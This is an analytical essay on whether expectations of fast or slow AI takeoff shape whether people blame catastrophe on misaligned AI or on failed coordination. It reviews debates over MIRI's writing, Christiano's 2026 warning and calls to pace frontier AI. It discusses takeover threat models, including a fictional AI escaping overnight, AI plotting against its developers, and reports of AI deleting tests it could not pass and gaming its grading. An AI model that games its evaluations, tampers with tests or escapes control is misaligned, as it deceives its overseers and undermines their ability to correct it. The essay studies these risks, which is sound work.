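For the first question, respondents could divide their probability among several periods, from less than six months to more than ten years. They should also say how much they expect AI to have changed the economy by the start of that period. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats how fast AI improves and how fast society adopts it as separate issues. A company could develop far more capable AI in six months while most businesses were still using last year's version.

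The second question follows the definition of a structural pessimist and produces a single number, which avoids most of the trouble with shares that must add up to 100%. Respondents would then need to say how much of that number came from deliberate misuse of AI, which is not a failure of coordination. A follow-up could ask whether the catastrophe would still happen if developers had as much time as they wanted. That would identify people who fear misaligned AI mainly because a race leaves too little time to fix it.

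Suppose 75 people replied to the survey, and their views matched the proportions of the hundred invented people described earlier. Fifteen of the 45 who expected a slow takeoff would be structural pessimists, compared with 3 of the 30 who expected a fast one. That is a difference of 23 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 41. So a survey as large as the one in 2020 could detect a link of that strength, but not measure it precisely. It would need to recruit enough people who expect a fast takeoff, and enough from both technical and policy work.

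To learn whether speed explains the difference, researchers could use the Forecasting Research Institute's method and ask the second question twice more, once assuming a three-month takeoff and once assuming a ten-year one. For example, people who expect a fast takeoff might give structural catastrophes an average of 15%, while people who expect a slow one give them 35%. If the first group raised its average to 33% when told to assume a slow takeoff, speed would account for most of the gap. If the average rose only to 18%, the two groups would mostly be disagreeing about something else, which researchers might identify by asking about the number of competing projects and the difficulty of alignment.

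However, someone who has spent years thinking about a three-month takeoff may give a hasty answer about a ten-year one, or carry over assumptions that make sense only in the shorter case.

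## Whether the location moved when beliefs about takeoff changed

If beliefs about takeoff speed explain where people locate catastrophe, some people who changed their minds about speed should also have changed their minds about location. Most respondents to the 2020 survey (69%) had lowered their probability for the fast scenario, but that figure doesn't show what they came to fear instead. Public statements of people's views before and after such a change are rare. One of the fullest came out of a 2025 dispute about whether the best-known argument for technical catastrophe requires a fast takeoff.

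### The dispute over "The Problem"

In August 2025, Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, posted *The Problem*, an introduction to AI as an extinction threat. *The Problem* predicts that AI with human-level generality will quickly lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. As an example of rapid progress, it cites Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. It also argues that many alignment problems don't appear in AI too weak to be dangerous, so people will have to solve them on the "first critical try", with little time to learn from mistakes. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

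In the comments on *The Problem*, critics replied that AI had often spent years near the human level, for example at chess, essay writing and coding. One critic considered a scenario in which AI about as good as people at software engineering, computer security and other remote work exists for three years before anything far better. The critic thought this would make it much more complicated to judge whether AI would take over, and that takeover then looked about three times less likely. By that time everyone would know that AI was a huge deal. People could study how misalignment arises, use the AI for alignment research, and give it jobs they wouldn't trust to a superintelligence.

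On this view, a 75% risk would fall to 25%. That is a big difference, but both figures measure the risk of the same catastrophe, a takeover by misaligned AI. The critic didn't suggest that three extra years would make competition the main danger. (It could become the larger danger by default if the technical risk fell far enough, as a commenter on Critch's post noticed in 2021.)

One defender of the essay agreed that gradual progress would give safety research a better chance, but doubted that it would produce the necessary breakthroughs and asked whether three years changed the conclusion. Another, a self-described outlier within MIRI, was about 70% confident that most of the essay's points also hold in a slow takeoff. This defender thought the critics were too sure of what the window would look like, and that their plans for using it would tend to fail together.

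A third defender compared AI to a dragon that a city is raising. While the dragon is small, people can learn from their mistakes with it. Once it is strong enough to burn the city, everything they have learned has to work the first time. The defender argued that this holds whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow, and even if there are a hundred dragons with different owners. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a post that collects critics' views, attributes the same argument to Yudkowsky and rejects it.

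Buck Shlegeris, whose 2022 argument about takeoff speed was among the best for the common explanation, replied that the dragon shows there is a risk but not that the risk is high, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He distinguished the level of ability at which AI starts plotting against people from the level at which its plots would succeed. If AI starts plotting well before its plots would succeed, he argued, developers can catch clumsy plots and test ways to prevent them. If it starts well after it has overtaken people at everything, developers will first have had help from very capable AI that wasn't plotting.

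Speed matters here because it determines how long AI takes to get from the first level to the second. Suppose that requires AI to become a hundred times more capable. Developers would have two years to work on the problem if AI improved tenfold a year, but two weeks if it improved tenfold a week.

Another commenter noted that carmakers learn a great deal from crash tests because the cars on the road are almost exact copies of the ones tested. Satellite makers learn less from their tests because, although they can put every part in a vacuum chamber, they can't remove gravity or reproduce all the radiation in space. Whether AI is more like the car or the satellite depends on the AI systems, not on how fast takeoff is expected to be.

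The third defender thought it was like the satellite, but worse. If two dozen things change when AI becomes able to kill its makers, people might notice earlier versions of twelve and imagine six more, leaving six surprises. If each surprise independently had a 90% chance of being harmless, the chance that all six were harmless would be 53%.

The defender, a technical pessimist, then argued that the world of 2025 was obviously not one where everyone looks for problems early and stops until they have tested the solutions. AI was already deleting software tests it couldn't pass, and no worldwide halt had followed. This was the closest anyone in the dispute came to moving the location of catastrophe. When critics argued that progress would be gradual, the defender began to rely more on the failure of companies and governments to stop. But the defender also thought that two more years of testing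 would not be enough, so in their view the technical problem was still sufficient to cause the catastrophe.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The same argument reached a wider public in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that the book barely mentions fast takeoff although its conclusion depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Collier thinks this follows only if superintelligence is so different from today's AI that studying today's AI teaches us nothing about it. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she expects people to have more than one try.

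Collier reports that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of her review, denied that his arguments depend on fast takeoff. He and Soares also deny it in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement. They call a rapid, self-improving takeoff "decently likely" but say that their main claim doesn't depend on it. They need only assume that AI will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. For them, the possibility of a fast takeoff is a reason to act soon. They compare waiting until AI is slightly better than people at everything to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when they were halfway to the Moon, which took them millions of years to reach and left only two days of the journey.

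In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the MIRI researcher Max Harms defended the book by pointing out that the AI in its fictional takeover can't improve itself much until it has disempowered humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story that way to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. Harms agreed that slow progress would help, but argued that practice on weaker AI doesn't give humanity a second try with AI that could take over. Similarly, if astronomers discover a killer asteroid late, engineers may know a lot about spacecraft and still have only one chance to deflect it.

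Collier replied that her language had been too extreme and that the book doesn't require a classic intelligence explosion. She still thought it required a radical break between the first dangerous AI and everything before it. In the book's story, engineers leave an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to escape. Others in the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED* answered that earlier AI had already produced thoughts like Sable's. They attributed Sable's new abilities to three advances by human engineers, which all seemed plausible given how large training runs work.

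Collier also questioned whether any particular level of intelligence is enough to take over the world. A superintelligence might need new biological weapons or factories, for example, and the biologists she had spoken to thought these would require long series of real experiments. AI could therefore outperform human experts for some time without being able to defeat everyone, and the outcome would depend heavily on how people responded in the meantime.

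By the end, the two sides were arguing mainly about certainty. Collier would have accepted a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that everyone might die. She thought MIRI's case was plausible without a sudden jump, but couldn't see how it could be certain. This is a good objection, because gradual progress gives people chances to learn, and Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that all of those chances will fail. But it is about the odds of a technical catastrophe, so someone could accept all of it, cut their estimate from 95% to 30%, and remain a technical pessimist.

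### Shlegeris before and after

Shlegeris is the clearest case of someone who changed his mind about speed and has described his views on both sides of the change. In his review of the book, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (September 2025), he recalls the argument he used to make about five years earlier:

1. If anyone built superintelligence with current methods, in a world like today's, everyone would die.
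2. Superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's.
3. Therefore, everyone will die.

The second step requires a fast or very early takeoff, since otherwise weaker AI will have changed the world first. He says he made this argument just before he started to change his mind about takeoff speeds. By 2022 he mostly expected a slow takeoff. By 2025 he pictured superintelligence arriving in a world that already had far more powerful AI than today's, with researchers used to seeing it do harmful things they hadn't intended.

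As a result, he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how great the danger is and what to do about it. He finds it "pretty unclear" whether people will survive, and he prefers fairly incremental safety measures to their book's proposed restrictions on AI chips. But he still treats AI takeover as the central risk and is quite sympathetic to something like the first step of his old argument. He called the book's first two parts the best explanation of misalignment risk for a general audience.

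Shlegeris's worries have moved somewhat towards structural problems. He notes that many reasons for hope depend on every company with dangerous AI carrying out safety measures competently, and he thinks it very unclear that they will. He also finds it plausible that people will intentionally or unintentionally hand control to AI much less capable than the superintelligence in the book. Both failures are possible in a slow takeoff. Changing his mind about speed seems to have broadened his view of what could go wrong, with misaligned AI still his central concern.

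Addison's worry moved much further, from alignment to races between companies, but Addison had changed two beliefs at once. Shah's forecast moved a little in 2021, and he didn't mention any change in where he located the danger. Three cases can't tell us much, because beliefs about speed could have a real effect that doesn't show up in so few people. In the earlier invented example, 27 fast-takeoff believers were not structural pessimists, and only seven of them would have become structural pessimists if they had come to expect a slow takeoff. If we picked four of the 27 at random, there would be about a 30% chance that all four would keep their old view of catastrophe.

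### Christiano in 2026

In 2021, Christiano was the leading advocate of slow takeoff and expected people to solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. In November 2026, he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *"Sock puppets"*, published by Forbes Australia that month, the worry is that training rewards AI for high scores instead of for helping people, and that AI is learning to game the grading.

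He has become more alarmed, but the cause of catastrophe he worries about is much the same. In his 2021 story, developers reward AI for results that look good, so it learns to make sure that nobody ever reports a problem. An AI that games its grading in 2026 is an early version of that failure.

It is harder to say whether his view of speed has changed, because the three years refer to when the catastrophe would happen, not how long takeoff would last. His growth test, which requires world output to double over four years before it doubles in one, is a rough check. A four-year doubling that finishes by November 2029 must have started by November 2025. If output grew by about 3% in the first of those four years, it would have to grow by about 25% in each of the other three.

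Growth like that would have to begin almost immediately. A takeover within three years would probably happen either in a takeoff that fails Christiano's test for slowness or before the economy had changed enough to apply the test. He may now give more weight to both possibilities. But in 2022 he already put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, so he could consider the three-year risk high and still think a slow takeoff more likely. If he now expects a faster takeoff, he hasn't had to change his view of what would cause a catastrophe, since he already attributed it to alignment failure when he expected a slow takeoff.

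### Takeoff as it looked in late 2026

Events in 2026 gave people reasons to change their forecasts in either direction. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article in Decrypt, the company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

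A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, 29 November). Both statements could be true, although his sounds like a reversal. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI's help might be keeping progress steady. The recent gains might also have come too late for the October report to include.

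Even a perfectly steady index would be evidence only of continuity so far, and would say little about how long the rest of takeoff will last. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander proposes measuring the later stages by the time it takes to get from human-level AI to AI that, with its own laboratories and factories, could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a year. He expects a gap partly because training data make it easier to improve AI within the human range than beyond it. He also expects AI to beat experts at first by being massively superhuman in some ways and idiotic in others. Neither of DeepMind's statements settles how long that gap will be.

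### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and in November he outlined a law in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require frontier companies to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories, and it would allow the government to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

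The signatories and Amodei fear very fast AI research, yet they ask for laws and international cooperation. That looks like the opposite of what the common explanation predicts.

But both kinds of pessimist could want pacing as a remedy. A technical pessimist might support a waiting period because engineers need time to find out whether a new model is aligned before it shapes its successor, and a structural pessimist might support one because no company dares to wait while its rivals carry on. We can't tell from the letter's 1,100 signatures how many signatories had either reason. Yudkowsky gave a technical reason for his far stricter 2023 call for a worldwide halt.

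Amodei's essay has elements of both. He announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. The aim of the training delay is partly technical, but forecasters at AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A company whose own delay gains so little time has a good reason to want a law that binds everyone.

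Under the proposal, the length of takeoff also depends partly on coordination. Suppose AI could design four generations of successors in 30 days each. That would take four months without waiting periods, and ten to thirteen months with a wait of 60 to 90 days between generations. Someone who expects governments to fail at coordination might therefore expect a faster takeoff. Beliefs about institutions can thus shape beliefs about speed, whereas the common explanation assumes the influence runs the other way.

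The philosopher William MacAskill's views challenge the common explanation more directly than the letter does. He co-wrote Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which warns that AI far smarter than people may arrive within ten years. It also rejects the view that everything then depends on alignment, and calls for preparing for a "disorienting range of developments". In a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he described himself as more optimistic than many about AI takeover and said he had written about the need to slow the intelligence explosion.

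The earlier cases included no clear example of someone who expects a fast takeoff but locates catastrophe in competition and failed coordination. MacAskill comes close, since he takes very fast progress seriously and much of his worry is about things other than misaligned AI. But his list of challenges is broader than those two problems, and he gives an intelligence explosion a serious chance without treating it as certain.

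### Changes in timing and audience

People who change their minds about takeoff speed have often also changed their minds about when advanced AI will arrive. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that takeoff is likely to be slower if advanced AI arrives later, and that institutions would then have more warning. Someone who moves their estimate from 2028 to 2045 may therefore also come to expect a slower takeoff.

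A change in timelines can also shift people's priorities by itself. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* suggests that efforts to prevent AI takeover probably do the most good if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years, and that efforts to improve the future in other ways probably do the most good if it takes longer. A researcher who accepted this could move from governance to alignment because they now expected automation sooner, without changing their view of takeoff speed or of what would cause a catastrophe. Many forecasters changed their timelines in the same years that Shlegeris and others were rethinking takeoff, so their published statements aren't enough to separate the two influences.

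Those statements also depend on the audience. In the dispute over *The Problem*, Shlegeris complained that MIRI had described a sudden takeoff while believing that a gradual one would end just as badly, which was like warning that America would be invaded on the east coast when the west coast was equally likely. The defender who had called MIRI's position an outlier replied that the intended readers didn't know the distinction, and that explaining it only to dismiss it would waste space in a short introduction. An outsider who read only that essay would have concluded that MIRI's case rested on a fast takeoff, when at least some of MIRI's authors thought the case didn't require one.
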